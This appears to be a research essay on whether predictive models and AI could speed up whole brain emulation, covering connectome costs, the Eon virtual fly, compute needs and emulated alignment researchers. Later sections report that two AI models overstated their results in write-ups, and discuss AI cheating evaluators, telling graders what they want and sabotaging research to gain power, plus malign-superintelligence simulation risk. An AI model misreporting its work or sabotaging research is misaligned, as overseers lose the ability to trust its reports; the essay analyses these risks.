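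No model can have copied these proofs from its training text, though conditioning could still have produced them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictive model can imitate the work of people more capable than any in its data, if the prompt makes such people likely. But a base model given the title of a paper that refutes a famous conjecture should usually predict a mistaken paper, since most papers with such titles are mistaken. Training therefore has to favour correct papers in some other way. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify correct proofs automatically, and reinforcement learning can reward the model for them without any human examples.

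Reinforcement learning can go beyond the human record. Networks starting from random settings reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a human game. The evidence for language models is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn forms of encryption that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. They expect post-training to teach models more new things as developers scale it up. Reinforcement learning therefore probably contributed a good deal to the 2026 proofs. Giving the base models the same problems, the same computing time and a proof checker to sort their attempts would be a better test of this.

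Whether a trained model still counts as a predictive model is partly a matter of degree. Suppose a base model would write a valid proof once in a billion attempts, and training raises this to once in a thousand. By the formula above, the training could still count as conditioning, but on something extremely unlikely. Conditioning on something that unlikely makes simulation risk overwhelming, which is a serious problem for a nanofactory design, though hardly one for a proof that a computer can check.

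The mathematical results show that AI can do original work of the highest order, but they are weak evidence that a predictor could produce emulation or molecular manufacturing. The training that probably helped most also makes a model less like a predictor. That training works best where grading is quick and reliable, whereas a new way to scan brains or place molecules needs laboratory tests. The results also make prediction riskier, because training text from late 2026 onwards will credit AIs with some of the best mathematics, which should make a predictor asked for an exceptional discovery more likely to attribute it to an AI.

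### Models trained on old text

One way around that last problem is to end the training data before AI became capable, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested. Several groups have since built models with early cutoffs for research in history, psychology and finance.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on English text from before 1913. The largest such model that *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes is Talkie, which was trained on books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals from before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Its survey also covers Ranke-4B, which has versions whose training text ends between 1913 and 1946. All these models are small, and most were trained on little text. The last row of the table is for comparison.

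| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| Research models of Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 550 billion |

These models can do ordinary language tasks reasonably well, and some can hold a conversation, though the Polish models only continue text. None of these abilities is close to designing a machine.

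Models trained only on old text show that a real cutoff is achievable with care. Telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date is unreliable, especially when later knowledge bears only indirectly on the question, as *Time Machine Experiments* notes. But later knowledge can also get into a model trained on old text. Modern AI systems that read scanned pages can insert present-day facts into the transcription, so Talkie's developers used conventional text recognition. Teaching a model to converse can also bring in modern ideas, so Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's example answers to words from its historical sources. They test the cutoff with 2,344 historical events. Earlier work described in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) instead checks whether the model assigns lower probability to events after the cutoff than a modern model does.

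A model trained only on text up to 1913 would give almost no probability to a malign superintelligence, but it would be useless for whole brain emulation or nano-scale manufacturing. It would predate both the electron microscope, which researchers use to map brain wiring and which dates from the 1930s, and the first microscope that could move single atoms, which dates from the 1980s. A cutoff around 2015 would include both microscopes and leave out nearly all text by capable AIs. ChronoGPT, a family of models built to test financial forecasts, has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, so the method extends to recent dates. Each version still lacks the science that came after its cutoff.

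Models trained on old text may be more useful for testing the proposal than for carrying it out. Researchers could give Talkie the opening of a physics paper dated 1935, have it predict the rest, and compare the prediction with what physicists found. Decades of discoveries are available for such tests, which would give a first measurement of how far ahead a model can predict scientific discoveries.

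## How close is whole brain emulation, and what could AI add?

Nobody has emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the fruit fly's brain, but they have imaged only about 0.2% of a mouse brain in comparable detail, and less than a millionth of a human one. AI already does much of the work of turning brain images into maps. It has helped less with working out how the mapped neurons behave, because that depends on experiments with living tissue.

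Emulating a particular brain requires a scan of which neurons it contains and how they connect. It also requires rules for how each type of neuron responds to signals and changes with experience. Without these rules, the scan would be like a circuit diagram that omits what the components do. Each person would need a separate scan, since the rules on their own would at best give a generic brain, but most of the rules should carry over from one brain to the next.

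### Scanning a brain

Neurons pass signals at synapses, junctions a few hundred nanometres wide, and the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so most researchers use electron microscopes. The researchers preserve the brain with chemicals at death, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image each one. Some machines instead shave or burn thin layers off a block of tissue and image each newly exposed surface.

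The fastest machines scan with 91 electron beams at once. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them, running day and night, would take about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one at that speed would take about 190,000 machine-years. Each machine costs $0.5 million to $10 million, plus about as much again for maintenance over several years. If machines last five years, scanning a human brain would cost roughly $40 billion to $760 billion.

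Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its details. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls its contents apart evenly. LICONN, a method from 2025, expands tissue about 16-fold and resolves about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth. It can also show where particular proteins are, which electron microscopes mostly miss. The protein locations help researchers tell synapses that excite a neuron from those that inhibit it.

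LICONN is slow. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that rate a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, collects image points 56 times as fast, but its resolution is far too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. Finishing in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at ExA-SPIM's price of roughly $175,000 to $250,000 each. Nobody has built this combination, and the cost estimate excludes the labour of preparing the tissue.

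Software then has to align the images, outline every neuron and follow its branches. One millimetre of nerve fibre can run through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them may cut a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour. Human proofreaders find and fix these mistakes. In an early fly project, tracing a neuron took about 11 hours of human work. By the time the FlyWire project mapped a whole fly brain, better software had cut this to 19 minutes of proofreading. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled, and the hardest ones took about 40 hours each in the largest mouse dataset so far.

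The cost of mapping a mouse brain depends mostly on proofreading. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, of up to 17 years, with $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. The difference comes from three advances: expansion microscopy; protein barcoding, which gives neurons distinctive combinations of proteins so that software can match their separated pieces; and PATHFINDER, a Google AI system that checks whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape.

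At PATHFINDER's speed, the new estimate looks possible, but with little margin. According to Schons, PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of human work, paid at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million. A human brain would take about 18 billion hours and cost $180 billion, so mapping one needs software that works almost without human help. PATHFINDER's results also come from one kind of high-quality electron microscope image, and may not hold for expansion microscopy, which produces a different kind.

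Barcodes could make proofreading easier, but they are harder to use in people than in mice. Viruses have to carry the genes for the barcode proteins into a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that one promising virus, which doctors could inject into the blood, reaches 5% to 20% of cells.

The table combines figures from the 2025 report with the estimates above.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
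|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Largest volume imaged finely enough to see synapses | Whole brain and nerve cord | 1 mm³ | 1 mm³ |
| Proofreading so far | Complete | About 1,700 of some 120,000 neurons | 104 of about 16,000 cells |
| Raw images at 10-nanometre resolution | 80 terabytes | 1 exabyte (a million terabytes) | 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes |
| Cost of a whole map | 33 person-years of proofreading for FlyWire | $100 million (Schons's estimate) | $3 billion to $4 billion for microscopes, and up to $180 billion for proofreading at PATHFINDER's speed |

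### Learning how neurons act and change

A connectome is a map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Researchers have had one for the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet the best worm models reproduce only a few behaviours, such as zigzag crawling. One reason is that the map leaves out some of the ways neurons signal to each other. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate single worm neurons and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those the map suggested, because neurons also release molecules that act outside synapses.

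In one part of the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. If other properties can also be inferred from structure, a detailed scan could supply many of the numbers a model needs.

Those numbers go into equations for each neuron. The simplest common model, leaky integrate-and-fire, treats a neuron as a leaky store of electric charge. Incoming signals add or remove charge, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. More detailed models divide each neuron into several compartments and track the channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs. Scanning destroys the brain, so a scan that misses something important can't be redone and would be useless for emulating that person.

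Researchers record living brains to set and test the equations. They have never recorded more than 90% of an adult animal's neurons at once, the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require before they call a model "whole brain". The best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons and up to a million of a mouse's 70 million. A crawling worm bends and swings its head so fast that software loses track of the cells. In mammals, light scatters before it reaches the deeper parts of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend working out how structure determines behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the result to larger ones.

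Progress toward whole brain emulation has been uneven since Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008. At that time, the only complete connectome was that of the worm C. elegans. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recordings of neural activity now gather roughly 100 times as much data per second, but recording still lags far behind mapping. It is as unclear as it was in 2008 which biological details matter for emulation.

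#### Why fixed connections are not enough

Most large brain models keep the strength of each connection fixed. Such a model can react to what it senses, but it can hold new information only briefly, until the activity circulating among its neurons dies away. Real brains form lasting memories by strengthening, weakening, adding and removing synapses over minutes to weeks. An emulated person with fixed connections might remember their childhood but would soon forget what they had just read.

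Connections that change strength are easy to add in software, but finding the correct rule for how they change is hard. One standard rule strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. This rule doesn't capture the effects of rapid bursts or of how often the neurons fire, so more elaborate rules also account for the flow of calcium into the cell. To check any of them properly, researchers would want to watch the same synapses for days in a working brain, but the methods that can image every synapse work only on dead tissue and so give a single snapshot.

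An emulation with a slightly wrong rule might pass a short conversation and then drift away from the original person over weeks.

### The virtual fly

In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced that the San Francisco company Eon Systems had connected a fly's connectome to a simulated body and that the result had "91% behavior accuracy". The number appears to come from an earlier test of a model without a body. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a leaky integrate-and-fire model from the FlyWire map and adjusted only one parameter, overall synapse strength, to match a known response to sugar. When they compared its predictions with experiments on real flies, the model was right in 91% of 164 cases, mainly about feeding and cleaning the antennae, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

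That result is impressive for such a simple model, but it doesn't mean the model reproduces 91% of what flies do. Its neurons are silent until a signal reaches them, unlike those in a living brain. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, also co-wrote the 2025 report.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the demonstration works. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model computes how this activity spreads, and the program reads the activity of a handful of neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Some of these set the fly's speed and direction, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. In the video, the fly follows a taste towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust and starts to eat.

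The simulated fly cannot learn and has no hormones, and its hunger never changes. Signals from its eyes reach the brain model but barely affect its behaviour, and Eon Systems had not yet given the body an escape response. The team also set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team showed that a virtual body's ability to walk is weak evidence that its brain model is accurate. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, and the fly walked even though worms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, who thinks a random network might have done as well in Eon's fly. He added that outsiders could not tell, because Eon had not published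 the details. Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The walking is therefore weak evidence that the connectome captures how flies behave. The feeding and grooming predictions are much better evidence, since researchers checked them by switching neurons on and off in real flies. It would be useful next to shuffle the connections in Eon's model and see which behaviours remain.

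People who say a fly has been uploaded and people who say fly emulation is out of reach mostly apply different standards. Researchers already have a model of the fly's wiring that gets some reflexes right, but not one that learns, has moods and behaves like one particular fly. Individual flies have habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left. Researchers could therefore record a fly's habits, scan its brain and check whether a model built from the scan shares them. Schons thinks the first real emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years.

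Better maps of the fly's nervous system will help. The FlyWire map stops at the neck, but the circuits that move the legs are largely in the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. In 2025, Berg and colleagues released a proofread map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. A further map, published in *Nature* in June 2026 and covered in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, traces how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. This map challenges the idea that flies control their behaviour centrally. If that challenge is right, a few command signals from the brain are a poor substitute for the missing nerve cord circuits.

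### What AI speeds up

AI helps most once the information is already on a computer. Besides tracing neurons, it can compress electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. The LICONN project trained neural networks to predict where certain synaptic proteins are from the shape of the tissue alone, which could save rounds of staining. Researchers can also fit detailed neuron models by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, instead of adjusting each number by hand as they once did.

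AI can also predict brain activity directly, with mixed results so far. One group trained a network on about two hours of recordings from a single zebrafish larva, and adding data from two other fish did not improve its predictions. Another group had more success with the mouse visual cortex, where a network with a core shared across eight mice made better predictions than networks trained on each mouse separately. Both networks match a brain's activity without reproducing the mechanism behind it, so neither is an emulation. For worms, one analysis found that a highly predictive model would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

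A predictive model might suggest a gel that distorts tissue less, a faster microscope or the experiment that best distinguishes between two learning rules. People would still have to test these ideas in a laboratory, and the physical steps take time. One expansion protocol takes four to five days from fixing the tissue to the final image. Genes that make neurons light up need days or weeks to take effect after a virus delivers them, and breeding animals that carry such genes can take months or years. More equipment lets laboratories process more tissue in parallel, but it doesn't make a gel set or a cell mature faster.

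Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons expects the first human brain to be emulated on a computer within the next few decades, not the next few years. At the present rate of AI progress, human-level AI will probably come first.

### How long would it take after human-level AI?

Even if AI could already do everything a good scientist does at a computer, there is a strong case that emulating a person would still take about a year or more. Researchers would first have to learn the rules by which human neurons change. They would probably do this by growing neurons from stem cells, and these neurons take one to three months to mature. They would then want to emulate a mouse, to find out whether their scans collect the right information before they destroy a human brain by scanning it. After that, they would still have to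 scan a person's brain, reconstruct it and test the result.

In one invented schedule, the experiments on neurons take three months, the mouse emulation two, the human scan three, and reconstruction and testing one. The total is nine months if everything works the first time, or 14 if the mouse emulation fails and the team has to repeat the first two steps once. Scanning a human brain in three months would also require about 64,000 of the hypothetical fast microscopes, at a cost of $11 billion to $16 billion.

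Some of these steps could overlap. Fixed tissue lasts, so a team could preserve a human brain and start imaging it before anyone knows the rules. The team would risk missing a protein that later proves important, but it could lower that risk by imaging several donated brains or saving some tissue for later. A wealthy leading actor could also build the microscopes in advance. With enough overlap, the nine months might shrink to six.

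Molecular simulations are still too short to replace the slow experiments. Simulations that follow individual atoms currently cover a few microseconds at most, while the channels in a neuron's membrane can take milliseconds or longer to open and close, and learning takes minutes to days. Very capable AI might find shortcuts that skip most of the atomic detail, but it would still need experiments to check them.

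The schedule is more likely to be too short than too long. It assumes that a few rounds of experiments will reveal the rules, but nobody knows how many measurements that would take. If a neuron's changes depend on its type, recent history and surrounding chemicals together, the number of combinations could be enormous. Testing memory is also slow, because comparing what an emulated mouse and a real one remember after six months means keeping a real mouse for six months, however fast the emulation runs.

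A quicker route might be to scan the brain without slicing it. Current methods are far from able to do this, since brain scanners for living people blur together hundreds of thousands of neurons and light microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep. An AI far more capable than humans might invent a better method, but a plan should not rely on that.

### Could this research speed up AI first?

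Critics of emulation research worry that it could lead to dangerous AI before it leads to an emulation. To emulate a brain, scientists need to know how neurons learn. AI developers could use the same knowledge to build a system that learns as efficiently as a person but has none of a person's values. They would not need to scan a brain, so such a system could arrive well before the first emulation. These critics conclude that the research is harmful on balance, even if emulations themselves would be safe.

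In 2017, Daniel Eth argued that it would be better to develop emulations before AI built from scratch, because emulated people could then manage the later transition to such AI more safely. Eth considered AI loosely based on the brain the least safe outcome, because it would be messy to align and might lack safeguards such as compassion. Eth therefore favoured nanoscale probes for recording neurons, arguing that emulation needs them more than brain-inspired AI does.

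Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, uses a similar distinction to argue for connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring. He thinks the cortex learns by a fairly uniform method that researchers may work out without a full map, but that human social instincts depend on many small, specialised circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where a map would help much more. Knowing how those circuits produce kindness or guilt could help people build AI with similar motives. The argument depends on developers building brain-like AI, and today's language models resemble a brain only loosely.

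It matters how much the research speeds up AI, as well as which kind of AI it favours. As a rough illustration, suppose neuroscience supplies 5% of progress in AI, and an extra $100 million adds 5% to a year of relevant neuroscience. AI would then arrive about one day sooner. Both inputs are guesses, but the first is probably too high for recent years, when AI has advanced mainly through more computing power and data and better engineering.

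An average like this could hide a small chance of a much larger effect. If neuroscience had a 1 in 5 chance per decade of revealing a method that brings AI forward by five years, it would advance AI by an average of about five weeks a year. The extra $100 million would then account for about two days, which is still little unless the money happens to fund the discovery itself.

The same $100 million would matter far more to emulation, since Schons estimates it would be enough to map a mouse brain. Maps also seem less likely than learning rules to help AI developers, who can already train networks without copying a brain's wiring. The objection is therefore strongest against research into how neurons change as they learn, which is the research emulation most needs.

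## How much would emulated researchers speed up alignment research?

Emulated researchers would probably speed up alignment research only modestly at first. With 1% of the world's AI hardware, a leading actor could run about 25 of them at perhaps five times human speed, and each hour of their experience would cost about $8,000. AI systems already do some of the same work for a tiny fraction of that. Emulations would be worth the money mainly where people could trust them more than AI, and that trust would depend on how exact the copies are.

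### Why anyone wants them

An emulation is software, so its owners could copy a good researcher as many times as their hardware allows and, within limits, run each copy faster than a living brain. An emulation should also start out with the scanned person's values, so nobody would have to specify those values or train them in. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, records one working group's hope for entities with superhuman abilities that are "aligned by default".

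Nick Bostrom weighed this hope in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Whole brain emulation*, a page by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, adapts his considerations. People have long experience of human minds, so they may understand an emulation better than other human-level AI. But humans can be selfish and cruel, and it isn't clear that human motives would survive in a digital setting. The world might also have to get through two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to more capable AI built from scratch.

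Eth (2017) answers the last objection in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that emulated people, who would think faster and could be more intelligent, would manage the second transition more safely. This requires emulations to come first, which is unlikely. If they come second, they could still help align later, more capable systems, but they would miss the early decisions.

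In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares three routes to a safe superintelligence: people do all the research themselves, they first build AI that safely does it as well as the top human experts, or they enhance human researchers. He treats emulation as one kind of "enhanced human labor". Enhancement matters most if the other two routes fail, because building a safe AI researcher probably requires some success at giving AI human-like values, and an emulation might already have them. Carlsmith supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would take too long unless everyone held back AI development. He finds using AI to rush to emulation no more comforting than automating the research.

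### What it takes to run one

Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report estimates the computing needs of two brain models. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second. Simulating 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses this way takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind this model needs. Its much higher advertised speed applies to multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which brain simulation rarely involves. Counting arithmetic alone, one emulation would need about 209,000 H100s.

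Moving the data would be harder still. If the program reads 16 bytes for every synapse at every step, it has to read 27 billion billion bytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes a second, so this would take about nine million chips.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second and almost nothing happens at a synapse between signals. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and calculates in one step how the synapse has changed since the last one. This removes most of the arithmetic and nearly all of the data traffic.

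The program still has to hold the state of every synapse in memory. At about 20 bytes each, including what the synapse needs for learning, the total is 3.4 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation would need about 42,500 of them. Deleting the weakest half of the synapses would cut this to roughly 20,000, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would behave the same without them.

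The time chips need to update their neurons and exchange signals sets a separate limit on speed. Each step of the emulation covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step can begin. At five times human speed, a step can last at most 20 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves about nine for communication. At ten times human speed, the whole step would have to fit into ten microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. Adding chips would allow higher speeds up to a point, but at a hundred times human speed a step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and back.

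This design therefore allows at most about five times human speed, and nobody has come close to that. A 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran about 120 times slower than real time.

### How many could run today?

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second divided by the number an H100 can do. An emulation depends more on memory than on 8-bit arithmetic, so the counts below are rough.

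AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. One per cent of that larger stock would run 50 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do 250 researcher-years of work in a calendar year.

The stock at the end of 2026 is probably about half that size. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts it at around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the stock would reach 52 million by the end of 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed total. That implies a total of 44 million, slightly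 ahead of that pace, but some of those centres were still under construction, so the true figure may have been lower.

One percent of a stock of 50 million chips is 500,000 chips, enough to run 25 emulations, which together would do 125 researcher-years of work each year. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the same share would run about 3,000 emulations after five years.

At $2 per chip-hour, one emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, so an hour of its experience costs $40,000 at human speed or $8,000 at five times human speed. That is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that a senior researcher might cost. An emulated brain would presumably still need sleep and rest. If it worked a third of the time, each hour of work would cost three times as much.

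Running all 25 for a year would cost $8.8 billion, enough to pay about 22,000 people $400,000 each. Copying the few good alignment researchers who exist still has some appeal, because there are far fewer than 22,000 of them and no salary would enable a living researcher to do five years' thinking in one.

One per cent of the world's stock is also a lot for a single company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI may have had slightly more. The 25 emulations would have taken between a fifth and a half of DeepMind's hardware. A government could run more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A tenth of that share would run 180 emulations, for about $63 billion a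 year.

### If a brain needs much less

All these numbers apply only if an emulation must reproduce the brain in fine biological detail. In 2020, Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. The detailed model requires 14,000 times as many, before any reductions in computation. The table shows what 500,000 chips could run under different assumptions.

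| What one emulation needs | Chips for each | Emulations | Researcher-years per year | Cost per hour of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed model, at five times human speed | 20,000 | 25 | 125 | $8,000 |
| 10¹⁵ operations and one byte per synapse, at five times human speed | 2,125 | 235 | About 1,200 | $850 |
| 10¹⁵ operations on an H100's ordinary circuits, little memory, at human speed | 15 | 33,000 | 33,000 | $30 |
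| 10¹⁵ operations on its faster matrix circuits, little memory, at human speed | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | $2 |

The amount of research varies 4,000-fold, mostly because of memory. Even if a brain needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second, storing one byte for each synapse would fill more than 2,000 chips. Those chips would have spare computing power, so the emulation might run faster than the table assumes, but it would still be expensive. To fit on one chip, the emulation would have to store about 270 synapses in each bit.

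Nobody knows whether such compression would preserve a particular person. Carlsmith's estimate is about matching what brains can do, and a network could do that without containing anyone's memories or values. An emulation that needs little compute might be possible if most synapses store details that don't affect how someone reasons or what they care about, but not if character depends on small differences across trillions of synapses.

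Developers could try distillation, in which they would run the expensive emulation, record its activity or behaviour, and train a smaller network to imitate it. The smaller network might imitate the next few seconds of a conversation well. Capturing how someone's beliefs change over months could require months of recorded experience, which would cost about $6 million a month at $8,000 an hour. The smaller network might also match the emulation's outputs without reproducing the processes that cause them, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation under Zanichelli and colleagues' definition.

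### Waiting for experiments

Researchers who think faster still have to wait for their experiments. If a share *f* of a project's time goes on thinking, and that part runs *s* times faster, the whole project runs

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Take a ten-month project with six months of thinking and four months of training and testing AI models. At five times human speed, the thinking takes 1.2 months and the experiments still take four, so the project finishes in 5.2 months, or 1.9 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

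The speedup depends heavily on how much of the research is thinking. A project that is 90% thinking would run 3.6 times faster, while one that is 30% thinking would run only 1.3 times faster. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, which people can judge mainly by thinking about it. Fast emulations would help most with conceptual research.

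Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments needed. If the emulated team in the example chose its tests well enough to need only half as many, the project would run 3.1 times faster. But emulations would occupy chips that the experiments need. If a laboratory gave half its hardware to emulated researchers, its training runs might take twice as long.

More copies would allow more projects at once, but they would not shorten a chain of experiments in which each depends on the last. Copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots. A team of 25 different researchers would probably achieve more than 25 copies of one researcher, but each team member would need a separate scan.

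### AI systems as rival researchers

The 20,000 chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy takes 8 to 16 chips. An emulated researcher who spent five hours on a 2,000-word research memo would cost $40,000. The AI model would use about 3,000 tokens to write the memo, which costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. Even if the model wrote a hundred times as much while reasoning, the total would be under $10.

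Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could run more agents. Emulations would benefit from the extra growth only if it came from improvements that also help brain simulation, such as more memory per chip.

AI systems still have clear weaknesses as researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their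 results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the method.

These tests are evidence about AI research in general, and their results go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 came out a month after Epoch AI published its results, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it set a record on Epoch's index of general capability. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The contrast fits Carlsmith's argument that automation is easier where people can evaluate the work. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but there is no comparable way to settle whether a research question was worth asking or whether an argument about a future AI's motives is sound.

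Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. He would then use those automated researchers to develop better ways of checking the rest, for example by examining a model's internals or having AI systems criticise one another's work. He also discusses ways this could fail. The AI might cheat its evaluators, tell them what they want to hear, or sabotage the research to gain power. Alignment is a young field, so there may be too few good examples for the AI to learn from. Developers might also not spend enough time or computing power on it.

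In conceptual research, it matters more who did the work. When a respected colleague offers an argument that others can't fully check, the others can still be fairly confident that the colleague was trying to get it right. It is harder to have that confidence in an AI, especially when models sometimes give the answer a grader is likely to reward. An emulated researcher could therefore be far more useful for conceptual work than an AI of equal ability.

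The comparison will probably be less favourable to emulations by the time they exist. If human-level AI arrives first, as Schons's forecast suggests, an emulated researcher will compete with AI that is at least as good at research. Developers will also have had longer to learn when they can trust that AI.

#### Predicting a researcher's best days

Hubinger and colleagues propose a way to get more from a good researcher that takes far fewer resources than emulation: a predictive model could imitate that person on a day when they are in a good mood and have slept well. Most researchers are far more productive on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of predicted best days could be very useful, even if the model never exceeds what the person could do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using the model to brainstorm, design experiments, criticise arguments and write code.

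This involves little simulation risk if the user asks for one day at a time. Suppose one day in ten is good enough, and the model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a malign superintelligence that could fake the output. The formula given earlier then puts the chance of a malign source at about 1%. If the user instead asks for consecutive good days, and each has an independent 1 in 10 chance, the risk rises to 9% for two days and 50% for three. The user can avoid most of this increase by spacing the good days out, since this researcher normally has about ten in a hundred.

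The method needs no brain scan and could run on ordinary AI hardware. But like the model trained on a diary, the predictive model might reproduce a researcher's style and favourite arguments but miss the private doubts that make them abandon a bad idea. An accurate emulation would have those doubts. The difference hardly matters for brainstorming, where people can throw away bad suggestions, but it matters more when they want the researcher's judgement on something they can't check themselves.

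### Could people trust an emulated researcher?

People could trust an emulation as much as the original person only if the copy were accurate. Carlsmith counts an emulation as enhanced human labour only if it is accurate enough to keep the person's motives, and otherwise treats it as AI with motives that nobody chose.

Small errors in an emulation could matter a lot. Antidepressants can change how people process emotions, and tranquillisers such as benzodiazepines can stop them forming memories, though neither changes the brain's overall wiring. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might likewise be coherent and recognisable but behave like someone on a drug. It could be overconfident or indifferent, which would be dangerous in a researcher judging whether an AI is safe.

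Such errors would be hard to test for because the scan destroys the brain, so testers couldn't ask the original and the copy the same new question. They could record the volunteer's answers before the scan and ask friends and colleagues to talk to the emulation. They could also teach the volunteer to solve a new kind of problem before the scan and check whether the emulation can still do it. But testers still wouldn't know how the person would have changed over the next five years, so they would have no baseline for measuring slow drift.

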